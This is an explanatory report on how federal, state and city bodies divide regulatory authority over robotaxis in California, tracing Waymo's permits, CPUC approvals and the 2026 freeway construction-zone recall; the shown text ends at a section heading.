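# Divided regulatory authority over robotaxis and its consequences for AI safety

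## Who has a say over a robotaxi in California?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with no human driver on board. In California, four kinds of public body deal with robotaxis. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, looks for defects in the vehicles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether they may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates electricity and gas companies, decides whether they may carry passengers for pay. Cities run the streets, buses and fire crews that robotaxis encounter every day, but have very little power over the cars.

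Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, provides almost all of the service. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used CPUC data to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026. This was a record, at about 51,000 rides a day, and about 50% more than in September 2025. Over the third quarter, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in California and its cars covered 33.3 million miles. The cars had no passengers on 47.9% of those miles, which matters because one of the two state regulators is concerned mainly with passengers. The growth has been fast. In 2021, autonomous vehicles drove fewer miles in all of California than ordinary vehicles drove in San Francisco in a single day, according to *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023), a fact sheet from the city's transport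 agency, the SFMTA.

Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures for the start of September of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and a few dozen in San Diego. The San Diego service had only just opened to the public, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the late October expansion included three California markets.

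Waymo's main rival, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, stopped operating in late 2023. From 2024 on, Waymo was the only company with permission to run paid robotaxis in the state, according to Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* (2025). It was still the only one in August 2026, according to the newsletter Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*; Zoox, another developer, was then giving free rides in San Francisco. By 5 November, the California DMV's list of companies with permission to operate beyond testing (2026) included Zoox, along with Waymo, the delivery firm Nuro and Mercedes-Benz. Being on the list does not by itself allow a company to charge passengers. Tesla is not on the list and holds only a permit to test with a safety driver.

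### What the software does, and what people still do

Engineers and regulators describe these cars with a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The Congressional Research Service sets out the levels in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). At Levels 0 and 1, the car warns the driver, brakes in an emergency, or helps with a single task such as keeping its distance from the car ahead. A Level 2 car combines such aids and can steer and brake for long stretches, but a human must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the human may stop supervising in certain conditions but must take over when the system asks. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no human within its stated conditions. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but nobody has deployed one.

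The most important legal threshold is between Level 2 and Level 3, because California counts a vehicle as autonomous only from Level 3 upwards. According to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, a Level 2 car therefore needs no autonomous-vehicle permit from the DMV and falls outside the CPUC's autonomous-vehicle programme, however much of the driving its software does.

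The "stated conditions" of a Level 4 car are called its operational design domain. They are the places, road types, speeds, hours and weather in which the maker has designed the system to work and the state allows it to. The DMV's list shows how much these domains vary. Nuro may deploy its vehicles at any hour in two counties south of San Francisco, at 25 to 35 miles per hour, in light rain but not in a storm. Mercedes-Benz has permission for a Level 3 system on certain freeways, by day, at up to 40 miles per hour.

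Within its domain, the automated driving system (the hardware and software together) must perform the dynamic driving task. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this task to cover steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. When the system fails or leaves its domain, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not require the car to stop out of other people's way, although a company applying for deployment must describe how its car will move clear of traffic where practicable.

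People can help operate a robotaxi remotely, and the DMV distinguishes two such jobs. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while the software keeps driving. A remote driver steers and brakes the car in real time. Hubbard counted 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026 that Waymo's remote team helped a stopped car, or about four for every hundred rides. Remote assistants and remote drivers both need a valid driving licence. The licence can be foreign, so they may work outside the United States, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

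### Why the law divides one car among several bodies

Authority over motor vehicles was divided long before robotaxis existed. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, NHTSA's 2017 guidance to the states, describes the traditional division. The federal government sets safety standards for new vehicles, enforces them and manages recalls. The states license human drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and regulate insurance. Separate rules cover carrying passengers for money. In California, the CPUC licenses charter-party carriers, which include limousine companies, while local bodies regulate taxis.

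Dividing authority over the vehicle, the driver and the passenger service works well enough for an ordinary limousine, because a different party is responsible for each. The manufacturer answers for the brakes, the chauffeur for running a red light, and the limousine company for leaving a passenger at the wrong airport. In a robotaxi, the driving system is both part of the vehicle and its driver, and at Waymo the company that develops the system also carries the passengers. If the software brakes too late, one could call that a defect, bad driving or poor care of a passenger, and each description would put the problem under a different agency.

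In 2017 NHTSA said that the old areas of responsibility should stay largely as they were, and it strongly encouraged states to leave the safety design and performance of driving systems to the federal government. This guidance was advisory, and NHTSA asked states that regulated these things anyway to consult it. But a state has to examine a driving system's safety design and performance to know whether the system is a competent driver. California's DMV now asks for a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, including evidence on the safety of the artificial intelligence and its defences against hacking. The equivalent for a human driver is a road test and an eye test. It is hard to see how the DMV could examine a software driver without also examining the vehicle's design.

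California adopted its robotaxi rules in stages. In 2012 the legislature passed SB 1298, which allowed companies to test autonomous vehicles on public roads with a driver and made the DMV responsible for regulating them. The DMV issued its testing rules in 2014, and its rules for cars without a driver took effect on 2 April 2018. That year the CPUC also authorised two pilot programmes for free passenger service, one with a driver in the car and one without. A 2020 CPUC decision made it possible for companies to charge fares, and in August 2023 the commission approved paid driverless service by Waymo and Cruise. On 28 April 2026 the DMV made the largest changes to its rules since 2018.

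### What each body can and cannot do

| Body | Legal basis | What it approves in advance | What it can order afterwards | What it cannot touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA: is the vehicle defective? | Federal Safety Act | Only exemptions from its standards; makers certify their own vehicles | Investigations and recalls | Driver licensing, traffic law, insurance, fares |
| DMV: may it drive on public roads? | Vehicle Code section 38750 | Testing and deployment, and later changes of area, road type, hours or car model | Cuts in fleet, area or hours; a person on board; suspension or revocation | Exemptions from federal standards; approval of passenger service; Level 2 cars, through its autonomous-vehicle permits |
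| CPUC: may it carry passengers for pay? | Public Utilities Code sections 5371, 5383 and 5387 | The carrier's permit and its plan for passenger safety | Data reports; suspension or revocation of the carrier's permit | The car's fitness to drive on public roads |
| Cities: what does it do to our streets, buses and fire crews? | Local traffic ordinances; Vehicle Code section 38752 | Nothing; the company only has to notify them in writing | Notices of noncompliance; emergency messages to clear an area | Permits, fleet size, service area |

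The four bodies differ most in when they can act. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. The *California Code of Regulations* summarises the federal Safety Act as requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, unless they have obtained an exemption. NHTSA wrote most of those standards for cars with human drivers, so its main power over a driving system is the recall, a formal correction that robotaxi companies often make by software update.

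The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the department to be satisfied, before it allows deployment, that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". After issuing a permit, the DMV can take it away or, since April 2026, restrict it instead. A carrier cannot hold the CPUC's permission for driverless service without a DMV deployment permit.

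California cities have little say over robotaxis. In San Francisco, the state decides whether companies can operate, how many vehicles they run and where, according to the SFMTA's *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) Policy*, and the city can neither revoke nor limit their permits. Most of the powers cities do have are recent. Their emergency officials can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. When a robotaxi breaks a traffic rule, police can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must forward to the DMV. The notice carries no set penalty, and under the State of California's *Vehicle Code section 38752* it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe.

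A dispute in San Diego shows how authority is divided between the CPUC and the DMV. In early 2026 the city's transit agency protested against Waymo's request to the CPUC to expand. It feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, as a power outage in San Francisco had left Waymo cars standing in the road in December 2025. In the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), CPUC staff approved the expansion and ruled the objections out of scope. They wrote that safe operation on public roads was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a question for a broader rulemaking. But the DMV had already approved the new territory on 21 November 2025, a month before the outage gave the transit agency its best evidence. Only the CPUC's approval was still pending, and its staff treated that evidence as out of scope. In May the staff did ask Waymo how it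 would protect riders during major disruptions, a question that was within their remit and perhaps prompted by the outage.

### Overlap and gap

An overlap exists where two or more agencies have power over the same matter. For example, if Waymo finds a safety defect in its driving software, it must file a report with NHTSA and send a copy to the DMV the same day. NHTSA can have the company correct the defect, and if there is a recall, the DMV may immediately suspend the affected cars for as long as the recall stays open.

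A gap exists where no agency has power over a matter, or where none uses the power it has. For years, the DMV left a gap of the second kind. It had broad authority to write safety rules, but its 2018 rules did not require companies to report when deployed robotaxis stopped in a traffic lane. The DMV learned of these stops from social media and the news, according to the State Assembly's paper, although they had become common. The April 2026 rules require companies to report whenever a driverless car stops in an active lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. The report must state how many minutes the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it had stopped on rail tracks.

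## What must a company show the state before it carries paying passengers?

To charge for driverless rides in California, a company must first satisfy the DMV that its cars are safe on the road, then show the CPUC how it will look after its passengers.

### The DMV's three permits

The first DMV permit lets a company test its cars anywhere in the state with a safety driver on board. The driver must have three years' experience, no more than one penalty point, no drink-driving offence in the past ten years and no fault in a crash that caused serious injury or death. A second permit allows testing with nobody at the wheel. For this, the company needs a communication link that gives its remote staff the car's location and status and lets them talk to anyone inside. The third permit, for deployment, allows commercial service.

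Few companies get as far as carrying paying passengers. In June 2026 the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, six that had received a permit for driverless testing, and three that had received a permit to deploy cars without a human driver. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to the end of November 2025, nearly half of them driverless.

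Under the 2018 rules, a company did not have to take these stages in order. Since 28 April 2026, it must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Light vehicles, which include robotaxis, must complete 50,000 miles of testing "at each phase", so a robotaxi company needs 100,000 miles before it can apply.

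The State Assembly's paper differs slightly from the DMV's account. For light vehicles, it mentions 50,000 miles with a safety driver, which would qualify a company for either of the next two permits, but no separate distance to be driven without one. The DMV's version is probably right, because the DMV wrote the rules and, for heavy trucks, the Assembly's paper also gives a separate distance for each stage, as the DMV does.

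Either distance is small compared with what a working fleet covers. Waymo's cars drove about 360,000 miles a day in California in the third quarter of 2026, so they would cover 50,000 miles in less than four hours. Testing on that scale can reveal that a system handles ordinary traffic badly, but serious injuries are too rare for it to show how often the system will cause them.

### How the DMV judges an application

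In its application for deployment, a company must state the operational design domain of its cars. It must certify that the cars can obey the rules of the road and meet industry standards for defence against cyber-attacks. It must also give the police and fire services a plan for dealing with the cars. The April 2026 rules added the safety case, which must cover the hardware, software and the company's operations. The company must now describe how a driverless car will come to a controlled stop if the driving system fails so badly that it cannot reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

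According to the CPUC, the DMV then checks that the company has supplied all the required information and certifications, and it must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Assessing the risk calls for judgement, since the standard sets no acceptable crash rate and does not specify whether to compare the cars with an average human driver, a good one or another company's software.

Most of the evidence comes from the applicant, which drives the test miles, signs the certifications and writes the safety case. The April changes to the application covered both the mileage and the safety case, and the safety case may matter more. Unlike a certification, which is essentially a signed promise, a safety case gives reasons and evidence, so the DMV's staff can look for weak steps in the argument and ask about them, provided the department employs people who can find them.

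To serve a new area, a company with a deployment permit must file an amended application and wait for the DMV's approval before it sends any cars there.

### The CPUC's four authorisations

A company with a DMV permit must apply to the CPUC for a charter-party carrier permit if it wants to carry passengers. The rules for these carriers are written for cars with drivers. They include a 19-point vehicle inspection, and Zoox had to ask for an exemption because its purpose-built robotaxi has no windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors, speedometer or adjustable front seat. Commissioner Matthew Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed revision of the CPUC's rules, would remove the need for such requests where no state or federal law requires the equipment.

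A company running an autonomous service needs one of four authorisations in addition to the carrier permit. Two fall under the 2018 pilot programmes and two under the CPUC's 2020 decision on fares (Decision 20-11-046, known as the Deployment Decision).

| CPUC programme | Safety driver on board? | Fares? | DMV permit the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No | Testing with a driver |
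| Driverless Pilot | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless Deployment | No | Yes | Deployment |

In the pilots, members of the public ride in test cars. The CPUC admitted Waymo to the Driverless Pilot on the condition that it charge nothing for rides. Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, is still at the pilot stage. In 2026 it became one of five companies with both a DMV permit for driverless testing and a place in the Drivered Pilot, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. Nuro can therefore test its cars empty, but it needs a safety driver on board when it carries passengers.

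A company entering these programmes must also file a "30-day attestation" confirming that it has operated its cars on California roads for 30 days. The commission wanted the fleet to gain some local experience before carrying passengers.

For Driverless Deployment, the authorisation that Waymo uses, the company must hold a DMV deployment permit, insure its cars and submit a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan must explain how passengers, with no driver to help them, will recognise the right car, get in and out safely, learn how the service works and reach the company during a ride. It must also cover what happens if someone hostile is inside or outside the car and, if strangers share rides, how the company will prevent and respond to assault and harassment. The company must describe how it handles complaints and show that these measures work for passengers with disabilities.

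### Two permits but one review of driving safety

More broadly, the Deployment Decision also requires the plan to explain how the company will minimise safety risks to passengers travelling without a driver. The most obvious of those risks is a crash, but the CPUC leaves the examination of driving to the DMV because the DMV regulates safe operation on public roads. The CPUC limits its own requirements to compliance with the DMV's permits and to matters specific to passenger service.

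A company needs permits from both the DMV and the CPUC, but only the DMV reviews the safety of its driving. If the DMV misjudges a driving system, the CPUC's procedure is not designed to catch the mistake.

This restraint seems to be partly the CPUC's own choice. The Vehicle Code assigns the regulation of autonomous driving to the DMV, but the Public Utilities Code lets the commission supervise charter-party carriers and do whatever is "necessary and convenient" for that purpose. Baker's proposal also counts passenger safety and carrier fitness among its concerns. The law might not stop the commission from asking for crash evidence itself.

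The CPUC has good reasons to defer to the DMV on driving safety. The DMV has more experience with these systems, and if the two agencies reached opposite conclusions about the same software, the company would not know what to fix. The main drawback is that the CPUC decides later, sometimes by many months, and does not use what has been learned about the driving since the DMV's decision.

### Tier 3 and Tier 2 advice letters

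A company asks for its first Driverless Deployment authorisation in a Tier 3 advice letter. The CPUC's staff review the letter and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it. Waymo and Cruise both went through this in August 2023.

After that, a company must file a Tier 2 letter for any service change that would materially affect its Passenger Safety Plan, and staff decide whether to approve it. Expanding its territory requires such a letter. The theory is that the commissioners have already settled the policy, so staff "need only determine as a technical matter" whether the request falls within it.

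Anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on certain grounds, such as a material error in the letter or a conflict with a statute or an earlier order. Disagreement with the policy is not a valid ground if the company is following rules the commission has already set. Opponents who lose can ask the commissioners to review the staff's decision. Several did so after Waymo's expansion into Los Angeles in 2024, and the commissioners upheld the approval that June.

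In the CPUC's record of Waymo's four requests, every Tier 2 request took less time than the original Tier 3 request, although the latest took only about six weeks less.

| What Waymo asked for | DMV approval | Letter to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days at the CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County (Tier 3) | Already in place | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
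| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula (Tier 2) | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Bay Area, including San José (Tier 2) | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle (Tier 2) | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

### Waymo's expansion of 2025–26, step by step

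On 21 November 2025 the DMV allowed Waymo to deploy in a much larger territory and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The new areas included Sacramento, San Diego, and more of Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026). At this step, the state judged whether Waymo's software could drive the new car in the new areas without unreasonable risk.

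Waymo wrote to the CPUC on 28 January 2026, 68 days after its latest DMV approval. It had written within nine days of each of the previous two. The letter contained a revised Passenger Safety Plan. Riders would be able to move their pickup point while the car was on its way, sound its horn to find it and press an on-screen prompt if they urgently needed help. If a trip was cut short, Waymo's support staff could send another car. The plan also covered the company's training for emergency crews and its handling of major incidents.

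By the deadline of 17 February, 29 organisations and individuals had written in support, including groups for blind people, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee protested. Waymo replied a week later that neither had questioned whether its application was complete or its plan adequate.

On 1 May, staff asked Waymo for more information on how it kept children from riding alone and how it protected riders when a major disruption hit the service. Waymo answered on 15 May. On children, it described age requirements for opening an account, ways of detecting a lone child in the car, and penalties for customers who broke the terms of service. On disruptions, it described its response teams, the changes it could make to operations, and its messages to riders. Staff then allowed ten more days for protests, half the usual time,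 and received only eight letters of support. They approved the expansion on 14 August, effective immediately.

They concluded only that the plan covered everything the Deployment Decision requires and that Waymo's extra answers responded to their questions. They did not report any test of whether the measures work, such as a count of how many children still rode alone.

Nearly nine months passed between the two approvals, and the San Francisco power outage happened during that time, but neither agency had to re-examine how the cars drive. The DMV could have reopened the question at any time through its enforcement powers, but the application procedure did not require it to.

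Neither agency decided whether the expansion would be good for the places it covered. The DMV's standard is about accidents and injuries, and a robotaxi that delays a full bus for twenty minutes may cause neither. CPUC staff left local control and competition with taxis to the broader rulemaking, which the commission had opened in 2025.

### Suspending, revoking and restricting a permit

Until April 2026, the DMV could discipline a company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking its permit. According to the State Assembly, it had done so to only two companies.

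Pony.ai lost its driverless testing permit after one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Tiny rounding errors had caused the software to falsely detect a loss of location data and shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the correction as sufficient for a recall of three vehicles. The DMV let the company resume testing in late 2022, but only with safety drivers, and then suspended its testing again over safety violations involving those drivers.

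In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV wanted fewer of them on the road without shutting the service down, but it had no power to order anything short of a shutdown. It instead negotiated a 50% cut, which was possible only because Cruise agreed.

The DMV can now impose such a cut itself. It can limit the number of cars in an area, or restrict the places, types of road, weather, speeds or hours in which they operate. It can also require a test driver or another employee to be on board. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. In November 2026 the DMV used its powers to ban Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Under the old rules, the department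 could only have negotiated with Waymo or stopped its service altogether.

The CPUC's rules still mainly follow the older model. If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the company's CPUC authorisation is automatically suspended too. But an operational restriction leaves the DMV permit in force, so it does not appear to trigger this rule. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the DMV's April reforms did not change the CPUC's requirements. A restricted company can apparently keep charging passengers under its existing authorisation if it obeys the DMV's limits.

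### The proposal on restoring permits and disclosing changes

The CPUC's rules are much less clear about how a suspended company gets its authorisation back. For the pilot programmes, in which rides are free, the 2018 decision requires the commission itself to determine that service can safely resume after the DMV has restored the company's permit. For paid service, the Deployment Decision says only that the CPUC's authorisation stays suspended until the DMV has acted, so it does not clearly require the commission to make its own safety determination.

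Baker's proposal, dated 4 September 2026, would give most of these cases to staff. The company would have to document that the DMV had restored its permit and show that it had resolved the condition that led to the suspension. Staff could then reinstate the authorisation if the company met the CPUC's own requirements. The company would also have to file a Tier 2 letter if its remedy materially affected its Passenger Safety Plan. Staff could refer a case to the commissioners if it raised a new question of law or policy, or an unresolved factual dispute.

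This is close to what Waymo had asked for. Zoox wanted the commissioners to decide whether to restore a deployment permit when systemic problems had put passengers at unreasonable risk. San Francisco's transport agency and airport would have let staff decide on restoring permits only for pilot programs with a safety driver, and only if the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the commission.

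The proposal could draw the CPUC further into driving safety than its approval procedure does. If the DMV had suspended a company because its cars failed to yield to pedestrians, evidence that the company had fixed the problem would be evidence about driving. Baker does not explain how closely staff should examine that evidence. The draft is also inconsistent about which companies it covers. Its order applies to any autonomous-vehicle carrier, but the legal conclusion behind the order mentions only the pilots and Drivered Deployment, and omits the programme Waymo uses.

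The proposal would also make operating domains public for more programmes. Under the CPUC's current procedure, they are public only for Driverless Deployment. Baker would add the Driverless Pilot and Drivered Deployment, with a map, a list of cities and counties, and the permitted hours, road types, weather and speeds. Companies in those two programmes would have one business day after the DMV approved a change to send the CPUC an update. Tesla objected that operating domains contain trade secrets. Baker answered that the rule would not require companies to publish the technical information behind them, and that the DMV already posts similar details.

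Los Angeles's transport department had asked for a stricter rule that would require a company to file a new 30-day attestation after certain changes to its domain, such as adding freeways. Baker rejected this, reasoning that established carriers have already shown their experience on the road. The DMV banned freeway driving about ten weeks later. Another 30 days of driving might not have revealed the problem, but the ban gives some support to the idea that experience on city streets poorly predicts a system's performance on freeways.

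The commission appears to have adopted at least part of Baker's proposal by early December. *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026) reports that it voted 5–0 to let robotaxi companies serve airports and dropped its own approval step for those rides, although the airport must still consent. The September draft required written approval from CPUC staff before driverless airport service could begin, so the commissioners evidently changed that part before they voted. They may also have changed the parts on reinstatement and operating domains, so it is safer to treat the September wording of those parts as a proposal than as the rule now in force.

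## What can the federal vehicle-safety agency do about a faulty robotaxi?

NHTSA cannot take away a robotaxi company's permission to operate, because it does not grant that permission. It can act on driving software only once the software is on the road, by investigating a suspected defect and requiring the manufacturer to correct it. A 2026 recall showed the limits of this approach. That spring, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. The company recalled them, changed their software and returned them to freeways, but by autumn they were entering closed lanes again. California's DMV, rather than NHTSA, then ordered them off the state's freeways.

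### How federal law deals with a defect

Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and NHTSA may later buy a car and test it. None of these standards covers how driving software must behave in situations such as meeting a row of traffic cones. If the vehicle itself meets the standards, a company can install or replace its driving software without asking NHTSA.

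The agency's power over such software comes mainly from the law on defects. Under the Safety Act, a manufacturer must correct a defect in a vehicle's performance if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident, even if the vehicle meets every standard. The DMV also considers "unreasonable risk" when it reviews an application for a deployment permit, but there the company has the burden of satisfying the DMV before its cars may operate. NHTSA becomes involved after the cars are already operating, and if the company denies that they are defective, NHTSA has to show that they are.

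NHTSA's investigators usually begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which they collect complaints, crash reports and data from the manufacturer. If they are still concerned, they move on to a closer technical study called an engineering analysis. The agency can then ask for a recall and, if the manufacturer refuses, formally decide that a defect exists and order the recall. The manufacturer can argue its case before that decision and challenge the order in court. Few cases get that far, because most manufacturers agree to a recall or start one before NHTSA asks.

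Once a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, the law requires it to report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and correct it free of charge. Waymo, like many companies, calls its recalls "voluntary", meaning that NHTSA did not order them, but these duties still apply. A company has more freedom earlier, when it judges whether a handful of incidents amounts to a defect.

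A recall does not by itself take vehicles off the road. Millions of Americans drive recalled cars that have not been repaired, and NHTSA issues no operating permit that it could suspend in the meantime.

### When the remedy is new software

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners asking them to take their cars to a dealer. Many never do, so NHTSA's procedures focus on getting the repairs done. NHTSA's letter acknowledging Waymo's freeway recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), follows this pattern by requiring copies of any notices to dealers and owners, and eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. But Waymo had no dealers or outside owners to notify. It owned all 3,871 vehicles and installed the new software within two weeks.

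The usual difficulty of a recall hardly exists for a robotaxi, so the hard part is finding out whether the remedy works. A mechanic can inspect a new brake hose, but new driving software might handle one set of roadworks well and fail at the next, or make the car worse at something else. NHTSA does not ask for test results in its letter, and the manufacturer can use a remedy without the agency's approval. The manufacturer is therefore the first to judge whether its remedy is good enough, and often the only one for some time.

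NHTSA reviews the recall reports manufacturers send. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because they might take a car onto a flooded road. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked the company for an amended report because the first had described no remedy. The agency can also open a "recall query" later to investigate whether a remedy was adequate, and can order the manufacturer to do more if it was not.

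The agency's recall query about school buses shows how long the process can take. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo had new software in all its cars by 17 November, before it filed the recall in December. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 cars and that violations continued afterwards. NHTSA opened its query on 6 November 2026. Its investigators stated that most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

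The update may still have helped. Waymo was giving far more rides in 2026 than in 2025, so the number of violations could have risen even if the rate fell. But the agency didn't begin formally examining whether the update worked until almost a year after Waymo had finished the repair.

### Pony.ai: the state first, then the federal agency

A slow federal inquiry matters less if a state has already stopped the cars. After Pony.ai's driverless test car crashed in October 2021, California's DMV suspended the company's driverless testing permit the following month. NHTSA looked into the cause, and in March 2022 Pony.ai recalled the three vehicles that had the faulty code. Because of the suspension, NHTSA could study the software without leaving the public in California exposed to it in driverless cars.

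The two agencies also had different questions to decide. NHTSA only had to establish whether Pony.ai had corrected the code, while the DMV had to decide whether the company should operate cars with nobody at the wheel. The DMV did not treat the recall as settling that question, since it still required safety drivers when testing resumed. No correction to the code could have fixed the later violations involving those drivers.

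Dividing the work this way was relatively easy with Pony.ai. An identifiable software error had caused the only crash, the recall covered three vehicles, and the company had no paid driverless service in California to interrupt. Waymo's freeway problem involved thousands of cars in several states, and its cause was much harder to isolate.

### Thirteen incidents in two cities

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Freeway roadworks are hard for a driverless car to handle because the lane layout can change overnight, traffic is fast, and people may be working on foot just beyond the cones.

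The first known failures of 2026 were in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April and five more on 19 April. Each time, a car failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into a construction zone. The road authorities had planned these closures, so in principle Waymo could have known about them before its cars arrived.

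On 20 April, Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings about the incidents. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes to improve how it learned of and responded to closures. In *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Parks describes the restriction as a suspension in Phoenix.

Then, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and into freeway lanes under construction. According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. The second possibility is more worrying, because a car could then detect roadworks and still enter them. In that case, the changes Waymo made after Phoenix might not have helped, because a better list of planned closures shows where roadworks are but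 does not change how the software weighs them against other hazards, such as a truck drifting into the car's lane.

One passenger wrote on social media the next day that the car had "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Waymo's recall report does not describe any car in such detail.

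The Field Safety Committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo stopped freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that it had restricted freeway operations voluntarily and "proactively notified state and federal regulators". The dates support the claim that the restriction was voluntary, since Waymo stopped the day after the Bay Area incidents, sooner than either regulator could probably have ordered it to.

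### The June recall and the return to the freeways

Waymo's Safety Board, a second internal body, reviewed the problem on 1 June and asked for more information. On 8 June it decided to recall the cars, and the company reported the defect to NHTSA on 12 June, within the legal deadline. The recall covered all 3,871 cars that had Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, which is expected when every car runs the same software.

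NHTSA's letter of 17 June describes the remedy as still under development. It notes that Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the interim. According to the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, which Waymo submitted on 2 July, the company had in fact begun to install new software the day before that letter. The amended report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
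| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the cars |
| 17 June | NHTSA acknowledges the recall |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 29 June | The last of the driverless cars has the new software |
| 2 July | Waymo tells NHTSA what the remedy consists of |

In its first report, Waymo had promised only "software improvements" and "additional operational protocols". In the amended version, it explained that the new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. When the software detected that the car might be in one, it slowed the car and responded better to emergency vehicles. Waymo had also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and give cars more remote assistance if they entered one.

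The list was sensible and addressed both the Phoenix and the Bay Area failures. But the report contains no test results, such as the number of closures the new software had driven past correctly, and it does not give the failure rate Waymo considered acceptable. NHTSA also received this fuller description a week after the first cars had returned to the freeways, too late to use it in deciding whether they should.

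Members of the public seem to have returned to freeways later than Waymo's first cars did in June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported the return on 29 July, and the next day Barmann wrote that Waymo's cars would be back on Bay Area freeways in the coming days. Waymo did not specify in its filing which cars or cities came first in June, or whether anyone was on board. A gradual return, with paying passengers last, would fit both sets of dates. If so, Waymo drove with the new software for about a month before taking the public back onto freeways.

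Neither version of the recall report mentions any regulator's approval for the return. Federal law did not require NHTSA's approval, and Waymo could lift the restriction because it had imposed it itself.

### Back into closed lanes

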